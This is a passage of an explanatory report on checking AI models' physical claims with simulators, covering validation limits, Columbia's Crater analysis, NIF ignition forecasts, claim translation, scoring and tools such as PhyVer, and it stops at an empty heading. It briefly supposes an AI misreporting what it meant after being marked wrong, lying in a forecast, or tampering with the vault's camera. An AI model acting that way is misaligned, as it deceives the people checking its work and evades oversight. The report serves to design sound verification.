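θ and δ can also compensate for each other. A basketball may fall slowly because air resistance is strong or because gravity is weak, and timings over a narrow range of heights may fit either explanation. Their predictions are similar near the data but differ further away. The committee therefore advises against reading the fitted constants as true physical values when the simulator has a real discrepancy. It also advises great caution with a golf ball, which lies outside the tested range of sizes and densities, because nobody is likely to know what form δ takes there.

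### Following a trend in the error

Roy and Oberkampf, who widen the prediction instead of correcting the simulator, still have to estimate how large its error might be under new conditions. In their wind-tunnel example, the mismatch between simulated and measured temperatures was 3.1 K at a supply pressure of 7 megapascals, 2.89 K at 10 and 2.8 K at 12. They fitted a straight line to these values:

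mismatch = 3.518 − 0.0608 × pressure.

At the tunnel's working pressure of 20 megapascals, the line gives a mismatch of 2.30 K. They then calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the mismatch from one new test should fall if the trend continues. The interval was 2.30 ± 0.97 K, and they added its upper end, 3.27 K, to each side of their probability box.

The interval is wide partly because 20 megapascals is far from the tests, and partly because the line is fitted to only three points. With so few points, the statistical formula multiplies the scatter by 12.7, compared with about 2 for a large sample. The interval would be wider still if the three points did not happen to lie almost exactly on a line. If the line were extended to 58 megapascals, it would predict zero mismatch, though there is no reason to think the simulator would be perfect there. Roy and Oberkampf guard against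 such results by never letting the fitted value fall below zero and by always adding the interval.

Their calculation assumes that the same physics causes the error at 20 megapascals as at 12. That may be false, because the air along the tunnel's walls might be turbulent at 20 megapascals. The interval for the tunnel's radius covers the main effect of turbulence, but if turbulence also made the simulator wrong in some other way, a line fitted to three tests with smooth air could not reveal that error.

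Condensation is a clearer case, because the equations in this simulator treat air as an ideal gas, which never condenses. If the simulator computes a temperature of 78 K, engineers know that condensation may occur, but they can't use the same equations to work out what happens afterwards. The National Academies' committee warns that an effect missing from a simulator may be unimportant in every test and still dominate the situation people want to predict.

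Roy and Oberkampf accept that outside the tested conditions, one must give up assessing the simulator's accuracy and can only estimate its uncertainty. Their method doesn't apply if the tests measured a different quantity, or if most of the data come from systems only distantly related to the one of interest.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers tried to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. They used a Boeing program called Crater, which calculates how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. Crater is simpler than most simulators. It consists of one formula, which engineers had fitted to impact tests:

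p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6)).

The depth p depends on the debris's length L, diameter d, density ρ_P and impact speed V. It also depends on the tile's strength S_T and density ρ_T, and on the speed V* needed to break the tile's coating.

The largest test projectile had a volume of 3 cubic inches. Boeing's analysts made two estimates of the foam's dimensions, which give volumes of 800 and 1,920 cubic inches. The larger is 640 times the volume of that projectile. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times. Nobody had tested larger pieces because engineers did not believe that debris of that size could hit a shuttle. The tests had also used single tiles, not groups of tiles as installed on the wing.

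The difference looks much smaller when set against the formula's stated limits:

| Input | Range for which engineers had validated Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |

According to the formula, tripling the foam's diameter while keeping the same proportions triples the depth of the damage, but no test had shown whether this held for a block 20 inches long. Someone who checked the inputs one by one might have thought the tests nearly covered this block, because only the diameter is out of range, and only by a factor of three.

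Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would expose the wing's aluminium frame to extreme heat when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. The engineers discounted the result for two reasons. They regarded Crater as "conservative" because it had predicted deeper damage than occurred in the tests, and its formula left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the outer layer. They therefore assumed that the foam had not penetrated the shuttle's skin.

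The first reason relied on a finding about small projectiles, but this one was very large. Crater had overestimated the damage within its validated limits, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls its precision outside them "unknown", so it might have overestimated or underestimated the damage there. The second reason was sounder, since the dense layer would resist penetration, but the engineers couldn't use Crater to work out by how much. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it for such a large piece.

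Crater's warning was about the tiles, but the fatal damage was to the front edge of the wing, which has panels of reinforced carbon instead. Analysts assessed these panels with a similar formula, fitted in 1984 to tests with small cylinders of ice. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and one of the possible paths for the foam ended in an impact at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that even 21 degrees would be safe. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody carried out another analysis of the panels. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

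Neither formula could show whether the wing was intact. Engineers had asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit, which might have helped, but managers declined to request them.

### Fusion simulations before and after ignition

The National Ignition Facility in California relies heavily on a much more sophisticated kind of simulation, and its researchers have had many chances to compare predictions with results. The facility fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The heated cylinder produces X-rays, which crush a small capsule of heavy hydrogen until some of its atoms fuse. An experiment achieves ignition if the fusion reactions release more energy than the lasers delivered.

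The National Ignition Campaign aimed to reach ignition but ended in September 2012 without doing so. A few months earlier, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the views of outside experts. The best simulations had predicted that the capsules would ignite, or at least that fusion would noticeably heat the fuel. But the campaign's main measure of progress was stuck at about a tenth of the value needed for a yield of one megajoule. Material from the capsule's shell began to contaminate the fuel at lower speeds than predicted. To match the observed implosions, modellers had to adjust the X-ray energy reaching the capsule by up to 60%, although better data on the shell material had recently reduced this to about 20%. The reviewers thought the simulations were of limited use for choosing the next experiments.

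Later work identified several effects that the simulations had left out or underestimated. Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, reports new simulations of one shot from 21 March 2012. A one-dimensional simulation, which treats the capsule as a perfect sphere, gave 125 times as many neutrons as the experiment. A three-dimensional simulation, which included uneven X-rays and the thin plastic "tent" holding the capsule, gave only 1.5 times as many. It is probably fairest to compare the three-dimensional result with the best earlier two-dimensional simulations, which were too high by a factor of 15.

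This was a large improvement, but the modellers already knew the result when they ran the new simulations. A stronger test came when designers used the simulations to change an experiment. In 2007, computers had been too slow to simulate the tent that held the capsule in enough detail. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025) recounts how later simulations showed the tent scarring the capsule as it imploded. Designers then changed how the tent held the capsule, and later experiments showed the improvement that the simulations had predicted.

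The yield of the first shot to achieve ignition, on 5 December 2022, was also predicted in advance. Simulations with a program called HYDRA indicated that it would be more than 2.5 times that of the previous shot, and the result fell within the predicted range. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15 megajoules.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* explains how a separate team had estimated the chance of success. Repeated shots of a design from August 2021 had shown how much the yield could vary between shots that were meant to be identical. The team used this information to estimate the defects a new capsule might have, and used machine learning to combine many simulations with past experiments. They put the chance of ignition at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the 2021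 design.

*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports that a forecast made before the same shot put the probability of ignition at more than 70%. One success can't settle which figure was better, because success is only 1.4 times as likely at a true probability of 70% as at 50%. Kelli Humbird, a member of the forecasting team, said after the shot that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model."

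The underlying simulations still contain a substantial error. *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (Swadling, Farmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that neutron production consistently peaks 400 to 700 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) later than simulated. Modellers can make the times agree by reducing the simulated laser power by 15 to 20%, but the error in measuring the real laser energy is only about 2%, so the reduction must be making up for something else. *Modeling Lessons from the Build-A-Hohlraum Campaign* (Farmer, Swadling and colleagues) says that simulations tuned in this way "are not expected to scale".

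To find the cause, Swadling and colleagues began with an empty metal cylinder and added the other parts of the target step by step, including the capsule and the gas around it. The disagreement with the simulations hardly changed, which ruled out several explanations. However, the measured X-ray emission at high energies was about 30% lower than in the simulations. Correcting for this reduced the timing error in one experiment from 300 picoseconds to 100, which is within the measurement uncertainty. But the correction is an adjustable number, and its best value seems to depend on the size of the holes through which the laser beams enter.

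A simulator with a persistent timing error could still forecast the ignition shot because the new design was close to ones researchers had already tested. They had raised the laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules, thickened the capsule's shell and made the implosion more symmetrical. Swadling and colleagues describe the simulations as powerful guides to such "local" changes but unreliable for large ones. The simulations could therefore be a reasonable check on an AI's prediction about a slightly thicker shell, but a poor check on one about a radically different target.

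### When the answer should be "cannot say"

To decide whether a claim lies inside the validation domain, checkers should first list everything that could affect the outcome, including anything the simulator ignores. For the softball, the list would include the ball's surface. Writing this list takes knowledge of the physical system, because an effect missing from the simulator will also be missing from its output.

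They should then check whether the tests covered the claim's combination of conditions. Suppose engineers have validated a simulator for heavy boxes on rough boards and light boxes on smooth boards. A heavy box on a smooth board is within the tested ranges of weight and surface, but nobody has tested that combination.

They also need to check whether the physics changes between the tests and the claim, for example because air becomes turbulent, a liquid freezes or a part breaks. The simulator's intermediate results can help. Even if the final result looks normal, they should be suspicious of a run in which the air cools to 78 K or a part bears more load than any tested part has survived.

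If the physics stays the same, the remaining question is whether the simulator is accurate enough for the particular claim. Let S be the simulated value and U its total uncertainty, including an allowance for going beyond the tests. If an AI claims that a quantity will stay above some limit T, then the simulator

- supports the claim if S − U is above T;
- contradicts the claim if S + U is below T;
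- cannot settle the claim otherwise.

If an important effect may be missing, nobody knows how large U is, and the verdict should normally be "cannot say". The exception is a claim that would fail however large the missing effect is. For example, air can only slow a falling softball, so a prediction that it will drop 100 metres in less than 4.5 seconds, the time it would take in a vacuum, is wrong whatever the drag coefficient.

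The same simulator can therefore settle some claims about the softball and not others:

| The AI's claim about the 100-metre drop | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It takes 4 seconds | Contradicted | Even without air it would take 4.5 seconds |
| It takes less than 10 seconds | Supported | The committee's widest ranges for g and C give 4.4 to 8.8 seconds |
| It takes 12 seconds | Contradicted | The same ranges give at most 8.8 seconds |
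| It takes 5.4 seconds, not 5.1 | Cannot say | An unknown difference in surface could matter more than this |

People should decide whether the simulator covers a question before they see the AI's answer. Otherwise they may trust the simulator when it agrees with the answer they expected and find reasons to doubt it when it does not. Columbia's engineers had good grounds for doubting Crater's prediction of deep damage, but the same grounds would have applied to a prediction of shallow damage.

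A simulator's prediction can be useful even when it is too uncertain to judge an AI's answer. For example, a prediction that a tsunami will flood a town may justify an evacuation but be too uncertain to mark an AI wrong for disagreeing. Forecasters face a similar difficulty with record-breaking weather, which by definition lies outside past measurements. Even within the validation domain, some outcomes depend on starting conditions that nobody can measure precisely enough.

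Anyone who reports an AI's score should also report how many questions the simulator could not settle. An AI might be right about 95% of the settled questions, but if those were only a fifth of the total, the score would be weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest. The unsettled questions also show where new measurements would be most useful. In the committee's example, the obvious next step is to drop a softball from a taller tower.

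## How is an AI's claim turned into a test a simulator can run?

A simulator needs a number for every dimension, load and starting condition, and people leave many of these out when they talk. Someone therefore has to translate an AI's claim into numbers and fill in the missing ones before running the simulation. A mistake in this step can make a correct claim look false.

Suppose an AI tells an engineer that a steel beam 3 metres long, 50 by 100 millimetres in section with the long side upright, sags less than 2 millimetres under 2 kilonewtons at mid-span. (Two kilonewtons is about the weight of 200 kilograms.) Getting from this sentence to a verdict takes several steps:

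| Step | For the beam |
|---|---|
| Identify the object | A steel beam, 3 m long and 50 by 100 mm in section, long side upright |
| Identify the conditions | A load of 2 kN pressing down at the middle |
| Identify the quantity | The largest downward movement of the beam |
| Fill in what the AI left unsaid | The beam is solid and rests on a support at each end; the sag excludes the effect of its own weight |
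| Choose a simulator | One that engineers have validated for small, elastic bending of steel |
| Choose a tolerance | The sag plus its uncertainty must stay below 2 mm |
| Run it | 1.35 mm, give or take 0.11 mm |
| Return a verdict | True |

He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, follow a similar procedure to test claims in research papers. Before looking at the evidence, they fix which cases a claim covers, which quantities matter in each case, and how those quantities must compare, including any tolerance. Otherwise, each new test of a claim might answer a different question.

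The beam is simple enough that a textbook formula can stand in for the simulator:

sag = PL³ / (48EI).

Here P is the load, L is the length, and E is the stiffness of the steel, about 200 gigapascals. I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. For a solid rectangle of width b and height h, it is bh³/12, or 4.17 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴ for this beam, which gives a sag of 1.35 millimetres. Suppose the stiffness could be off by 5%, and the height by a millimetre, which changes the sag by 3%. Adding the 5% and 3% directly gives an uncertainty of 0.11 millimetres, so the claim is comfortably true.

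If the AI had said "about 1.4 millimetres", the checkers would have had to decide what "about" means. If it means anything that rounds to 1.4, the range is 1.35 to 1.45 millimetres, and the computed sag is right at the edge of that range. If it means within 20%, the claim would be true.

### Filling in what the AI left unsaid

The AI never said how the supports hold the beam. "Mid-span" suggests that there is one at each end, but the beam might rest on them or they might clamp it. A clamped beam sags only 0.34 millimetres, so the claim is true either way. Some other omissions would matter more:

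| Detail the AI leaves out | Sag under the possible readings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the two supports clamp the beam | 1.35 mm resting, 0.34 mm clamped | True |
| Where the load sits between the supports | 1.35 mm in the middle, less anywhere else | True |
| Whether both ends have a support | 1.35 mm with two, 6.75 mm at the free end if one end is clamped and the other has no support | Undecided |
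| Which side is upright | 1.35 mm with the long side upright, 5.4 mm lying flat | Undecided |
| Whether the beam is solid | 1.35 mm if solid, 3.2 mm if hollow with walls 5 mm thick | Undecided |
| Whether the sag includes the effect of the beam's own weight | 1.35 mm without it, 1.84 mm with it | True, but only just |

If every plausible reading of a claim gives the same verdict, checkers can return that verdict without knowing which reading the AI meant. If the verdicts differ, then before the AI learns the result, checkers should ask it what it assumed. Otherwise an AI that got the answer wrong could say it had meant a different beam. Similarly, checkers who want to find an AI at fault may be tempted to pick the one reading that makes it wrong.

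Some claims are too vague for anyone to list their possible readings. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gives an example of a relatively easy claim in its 2024 call for research proposals, *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)*: "Steel can maintain structural integrity up to 400 degrees Celsius." To simulate even this, someone would have to choose a grade of steel, a load and a length of time, and decide what counts as losing integrity. A sensible test, used in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), is whether a third party could answer yes or no without guessing. A claim that a material is "strong" or "better" fails this test unless it comes with a measurable criterion.

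He and colleagues give some idea of how often translation succeeds. They started with 243 claims from research papers, tied 54 of them to evidence, and reached a verdict on 40. Eight of the 40 appeared to be false. Two of those were real mistakes in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. Four others arose in translation, from faults in the structured records that He and colleagues were testing rather than in the papers.

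### Setting up the right simulation

Language models can also set up the simulation, which saves work but can introduce errors. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) warns that a model may write the wrong boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of an object. If it clamped the beam's ends when they should rest freely, the program would run normally and return a sag of 0.34 millimetres. An AI that had correctly predicted a sag of more than 1 millimetre would then be marked wrong. The paper also cites a benchmark in which the best language-model agent wrote commands that ran 88% of the time but fully solved none of the problems. The paper's own system keeps the language model away from the solver code.

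*LatticeMind* (2026), a system for quantum-mechanical simulations of materials, therefore distinguishes between producing output files, completing all the stages of a calculation, and getting a result within a preset tolerance of the right one. People checking a new claim don't have the right result to compare with, but they can still try the set-up on a similar problem with a known answer, such as the beam. *MarkovSim* (2026) ran each of its test problems three times because a language model may solve a problem in one run and fail on it in the next, which is also a reason to repeat the check on the set-up.

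A checking program can also run correctly but test the wrong thing. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) concludes that the checker must derive the quantity it certifies and never accept it from the model. In the beam formula, that means calculating I from the beam's dimensions and orientation. If the beam were lying flat and the AI supplied the value of I for an upright one, the formula would give 1.35 millimetres and the checker would confirm a false claim.

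### Scoring a stated probability

An AI may give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. This is useful because an honest best guess may not show how sure the AI is.

Suppose the load on the beam varies from one use to the next, following a bell curve with an average of 2.85 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 0.45. The AI predicts a 70% chance that the beam will sag more than 2 millimetres in the next use. To check this, people draw many loads at random from the curve, run the simulator once for each, and count how often the sag exceeds the limit. The beam sags past the limit when the load is above 2.96 kilonewtons, which happens in about 40% of runs.

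They can then use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The AI's average score over the runs is

0.4 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.33.

A forecast of 40% would have scored 0.24. In general, if the event occurs in a fraction q of the runs, a forecast of p scores

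q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is unavoidable because the loads vary. The second, 0.09 here, is the penalty for a wrong probability. This penalty is smallest when p equals q, so an AI trying to get the best expected score should state the probability it believes. But a poor score, like a false answer, can come from a mistake or a lie.

The score also depends on the loads the checkers chose. If the average load were 3.2 kilonewtons, the beam would exceed the limit in 70% of runs, and the AI's forecast would be exactly right. The AI therefore needs the same information about the loads as the checkers have. The number of runs also matters, because with only 100, the measured frequency could easily be off by ten percentage points.

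If nobody knows whether the beam is clamped by its supports or only rests on them, the checkers should run each case separately, as Roy and Oberkampf did with the wind tunnel's radius. The sag exceeds 2 millimetres in 40% of runs if the beam rests on its supports and almost never if it is clamped, so a predicted probability of 70% is too high in both cases.

### PhyVer's verdicts on materials

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PHYVER*, automated the whole path from sentence to verdict for claims about materials. One of their examples is the claim that an alloy of 20% aluminium and 80% zinc at 870 K is a solid at equilibrium and a semiconductor with a band gap of around 0.3 electronvolts. (The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Metals have none.)

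Their system, PhyVer, first has a language model split the claim into an object, conditions and claimed properties. A generative model trained on crystal structures then proposes positions for the atoms, in this case eight of zinc and two of aluminium. These positions often put some atoms unrealistically close together, so PhyVer relaxes the structure by moving the atoms until their energy is as low as possible.

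For speed, PhyVer computes the forces between atoms with a machine-learned potential, which approximates quantum-mechanical calculations and may share errors with the AI under test. It repeatedly heats the simulated atoms, cools them to 0 K and relaxes them again, and keeps the structure with the lowest energy. PhyVer can then use density functional theory (DFT), a slower quantum-mechanical method, to compute properties such as the band gap. A language model then compares the results with the claim and chooses one of five verdicts: true, possibly true, uncertain, possibly false or false.

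For the alloy, DFT gave a gap of 1.51 electronvolts, not 0.3. It also gave forces of up to 0.99 electronvolts per ångström on the atoms, whereas a structure at equilibrium should have almost none. PhyVer rejected the claim with a score of −2, on a scale where −2 means false and +2 means true. The experts had also given it −2.

Chen and colleagues tested PhyVer on 25 claims about alloys, semiconductors and batteries that experts had written and rated. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judge the claims from the text alone and with PhyVer's evidence. With the evidence, the average distance from the experts' score fell from 1.54 levels to 1.20, and the share of verdicts within one level of that score rose from 50% to 70%.

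These figures are weak evidence of an improvement, because with at most 25 claims, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. PhyVer's figures are possible only if 10 or 20 of the claims were scored, and those for GPT-5.1 alone only if 24 were, so the two were probably scored on different sets of claims. Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

The experts' ratings may not be stable either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge funding from DARPA's SciFy programme, which also compares AI assessments with those of experts. A member of another SciFy team recalled in Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* that experts changed their assessment 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis.

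### Where PhyVer's translation goes wrong

The claim concerns the alloy at 870 K, but PhyVer tested a structure relaxed at 0 K. Whether a material is solid or liquid depends on both its energy and its entropy (roughly, the number of ways its atoms can be arranged), and entropy matters more as the temperature rises. The energy of one structure at 0 K doesn't include entropy. The large forces may only mean that the relaxation stopped too early, or that the learned potential and DFT disagree about where the atoms should be, so they don't show that the alloy melts by 870 K. A better test would be to simulate solid and liquid alloy side by side at 870 K and see which one grows.

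The calculated band gap of 1.51 electronvolts is doubtful too. Alloys of aluminium and zinc are metals, so the true gap is zero, and the claim's value of 0.3 was closer. The calculated gap is wrong probably because the DFT calculation treated the ten atoms as an isolated cluster instead of part of a large crystal. PhyVer was right to reject the claim, but its evidence was poor.

In another example, the claim is that phosphorus atoms squeezed between the atoms of a silicon crystal are unstable compared with phosphorus atoms that replace silicon atoms. Testing this takes two structures, one of each kind, but PhyVer built only the first. It then checked for low forces, found forces of up to 2.3 electronvolts per ångström, and marked this part of the claim as failed. But large forces are a sign of instability, as claimed, so PhyVer seems to have tested the opposite of the claim.

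PhyVer scored the claim −1 and the experts labeled it −2, which counts as agreement within one level. The experts' label is puzzling, because phosphorus normally does replace silicon atoms, which suggests the claim is true. A verdict of "undecided" would have been safer, but Chen and colleagues still regard the failing verdict as correct, even though they accept that the comparison needs the second structure.

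A claim that something is possible is especially hard to refute this way. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 197 materials claims from the same DARPA programme, counts a claim as feasible if a sufficiently skilled team could achieve what it describes with current knowledge and technology. Even if one computer-generated structure is unstable, another arrangement of the same atoms might work.

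### Other systems that make the checks explicit

PhyVer leaves the final comparison to a language model, which may weigh the same evidence differently each time. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) relies more on fixed rules. It checks whether AI-generated videos match their prompts by measuring what happens on screen, not by running a simulator. A language model writes a list of checks from the prompt before the system looks at any of the video, so the model can't fit the checks to what the video shows.

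Other programs then track objects, count them and time events. They can return no result, for example when an object is too small to track. If any check contradicts part of the prompt, VeriPhy marks that part as contradicted. It marks the part as supported only if every check supports it, and otherwise as unknown. The same rule would suit the alloy claim, which is false if the alloy is not solid or not a semiconductor.

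VeriPhy found 228 of the 304 flaws that a person had noted in 149 videos. The same language model found 222 when asked to list the flaws, and a method that used one yes-or-no question for each part of the prompt found 164. VeriPhy's main benefit is therefore its record of the evidence for each verdict, though that evidence is often only a model's opinion. Xu and colleagues inspected the plans for 22 videos and found that only 27 of 233 claims had been assigned a specialised measurement.

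MechSim, the system that Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026) present in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, lists the simulator's own assumptions, changes one, reruns the simulator and records how much the average result shifts. For the beam, switching from resting to clamped ends would reduce the sag by about 1 millimetre. In one of the paper's examples, an epidemic simulator predicts that closing schools will reduce infections, and users need to know whether this prediction depends on its assumptions about contact between children.

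Yang and colleagues also had MechSim choose between simulators for forecasting COVID-19 deaths, retail demand or measles cases, and measured how much larger the error was than with the best choice in hindsight. For retail demand, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the excess error was 4.25, compared with 5.42 for the best of three rival methods. MechSim did better than its rivals in most settings. In a separate test of choosing policies, the "correct" ranking came from a more detailed simulator, so those results show agreement with that simulator, not with a real epidemic.

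*World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) has the AI spell out its own claim. The model is given a picture and a question. Along with its answer, it must describe the initial state, the change it predicts and the resulting state, and list its assumptions. A program then checks whether the description is physically possible and consistent with the answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 42% of correct answers came with a description that failed these checks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate of the seven models tested. An AI could make this kind of mistake with the beam by using the formula for clamped ends. Its answer, "less than 2 millimetres", would be correct, but its description would show that it had assumed the wrong kind of beam.

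The checking program can be wrong. People who reviewed 400 of the descriptions did not confirm about a fifth of the errors it reported in the predicted changes. It abstained on 7.2% of them, mostly because nobody had specified the friction or elasticity. The descriptions fix one reading of a model's claim before the result is known. Bourigault does not assume that they also show how the model reached its answer, since it may list assumptions it never used.

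*VisPhyWorld* (2026) requires a model to commit to more detail by reconstructing the scene in a video as code that a computer can run. Code for the beam would have to specify the supports, the load and the orientation, so nobody would need to guess them. Checkers would still have to compare the code with the original sentence, because an AI could make a claim about one beam and simulate another.

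## Which claims can a simulator not settle?

Some claims stay out of reach even when everyone agrees what they mean and the simulator's equations are accurate. The SmartVault, the imaginary building that guards a diamond, provides an example of each kind:

| Kind of claim | Example | Why a simulation does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the present | The diamond is in the vault now | The answer depends on the starting state, which someone has to observe |
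| One outcome of a chaotic process | It will rain on the vault 30 days from now | Tiny errors in the starting state grow until they swamp the forecast |
| A very rare event | The lock fails less than once in 10 million uses | It takes too many runs, and the extremes of the inputs are uncertain |
| The behaviour of a very complicated system | A new sleeping gas would not harm the guards | Nobody can compute a human body in enough detail |
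| A human choice | Nobody will try to rob the vault this year | The equations don't predict what people decide |
| An intention | The woman carrying the diamond out is stealing it | A theft and a delivery can involve the same movements |
| A cause | The camera failed because someone cut its power | Other causes would leave the same blank screen |
| The AI's own thinking | The AI never considered tampering with the camera | The simulation covers the vault, not the AI |

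### Facts about the present

A simulator computes what follows from a starting state. Given the diamond's position and a plan for the vault's machinery, it can show whether the plan would move the diamond. It can't show where the diamond is now, because the same equations apply whether the diamond starts on its pedestal or in a robber's bag.

An earlier observation helps a little. If an inspector saw the diamond at noon and nobody has entered the vault since, a simulation can show where the diamond should be at one o'clock. But checking that nobody has entered also requires observing the vault.

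*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that even a perfect model of physics could not by itself settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from physical laws. Collecting such biological data can be harder than writing the simulator. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) cites a Google project that took several years to map one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

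### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow roughly exponentially. If an error e₀ doubles every τ days, it reaches size e after

t = τ × log₂(e / e₀).

If the error in a weather forecast starts at 1% of the weather's natural variation and doubles every 1.5 days, it reaches 100%, where the forecast is useless, after 1.5 × log₂(100), or about 10 days. This doubling time is realistic, since *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports 33 to 37 hours for several AI weather models.

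Cutting the initial measurement error to a tenth extends a forecast by only five days. The gain is even smaller in the real atmosphere, because very small errors double faster than large ones, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. Suppose the first halving of the initial error adds 1.5 days, and each further halving adds only 80% as much as the one before. Then better instruments can never add more than 7.5 days in total. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

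*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that limit with skilful "forecasts" of past weather at least 33 days ahead. The researchers produced them by adjusting the starting conditions to reduce the forecast error, which requires knowing how the weather turned out. The result suggests that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than people thought, but it doesn't provide a way to check a forecast for next month. The same starting conditions also helped less in a second weather model, so part of the adjustment probably compensated for faults in the first.

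Even for forecasts up to two weeks ahead, a physics simulator may not be the best judge. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of forecast skill. Someone who marked an AI's eight-day forecast wrong because a physics simulator disagreed might be relying on the less accurate model.

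A simulator can settle statistical claims about a chaotic system even when it cannot settle particular forecasts. One very simple chaotic system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). A small error in x doubles at each step on average, so sequences that start at 0.3 and 0.3000001 are unrelated after about 23 steps. Yet in the long run, both spend a third of their time below 0.25, because how often each range of values comes up depends only on the rule, even though the starting point determines which values come when.

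Small changes in today's weather will alter which days in July are wet, but they hardly affect how much warmer July is than January, which depends on sunlight. A simulator can therefore check claims about averages and frequencies much further ahead than claims about a particular day, provided its equations get the slower-changing influences right.

### Rare events

If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without the event, people can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n. To rule out a probability of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 runs without the event.

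The same rule applies to real trials. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. Reaching 95% confidence would take three million safe miles.

The National Academies' committee considers simple counting infeasible for very rare events. For example, the load on the steel beam varies from use to use, with an average of 2.85 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 0.45. If the loads follow a bell curve and any load above 4.65 kilonewtons damages the beam, damage occurs about once in 32,000 uses. Counting would take some 7 million runs to estimate that probability to within 13%. One alternative is importance sampling, in which people deliberately simulate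 extreme cases and then correct for having done so.

Instead, people can draw the loads from a bell curve centred on the limit, 4.65, so that half the runs exceed it. They then weight each run by how likely its load is under the real curve, divided by how likely it is under the substitute. With these weights, 1,000 runs give the same precision.

More simulator runs can't correct a wrong assumption about the loads. If their true standard deviation is 0.50 rather than 0.45, damage is five times as likely, and it would take about 200 measured loads to tell the two values apart. Real loads might also depart from the bell curve at the extremes, where there are hardly any measurements to show it.

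### Systems too costly to compute

Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and a direct simulation has to resolve the smallest as well as the largest. The computing this takes depends on the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's momentum with its viscosity. As a rule of thumb, the number of grid cells grows with the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, and the total computing grows with its cube. If the same flow moves ten times faster, simulating it therefore takes about a thousand times as much computing. At a Reynolds number of 10 million, which is typical of an aircraft wing, the rule gives about 6 × 10¹⁵ cells.

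Engineers and forecasters therefore replace the small eddies with approximate formulas. ERA5, the record of past weather on which many AI models train, comes from a weather model with cells about 31 kilometres across, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues note. That model represents everything smaller, including most clouds, only through such formulas. The National Academies' committee describes similar compromises at a University of Texas centre that simulates how a space capsule's heat shield burns away during re-entry. It says the best models of some of the processes involved are "known to include sizable errors".

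Electrons are harder to simulate, because each one's behaviour depends on all the others. Describing one electron on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction takes 1,000 numbers. Two electrons take a million, and the ten in a water molecule take 10³⁰. Chemists get useful answers for many materials from approximations such as density functional theory, which doesn't store this full description. These approximations are least reliable where electrons influence one another strongly, as in some superconductors.

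Simulations in biology face these difficulties and also lack data. Dickson points to a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal" cell containing about 2 billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated than the simulated one.

### People, causes and the AI itself

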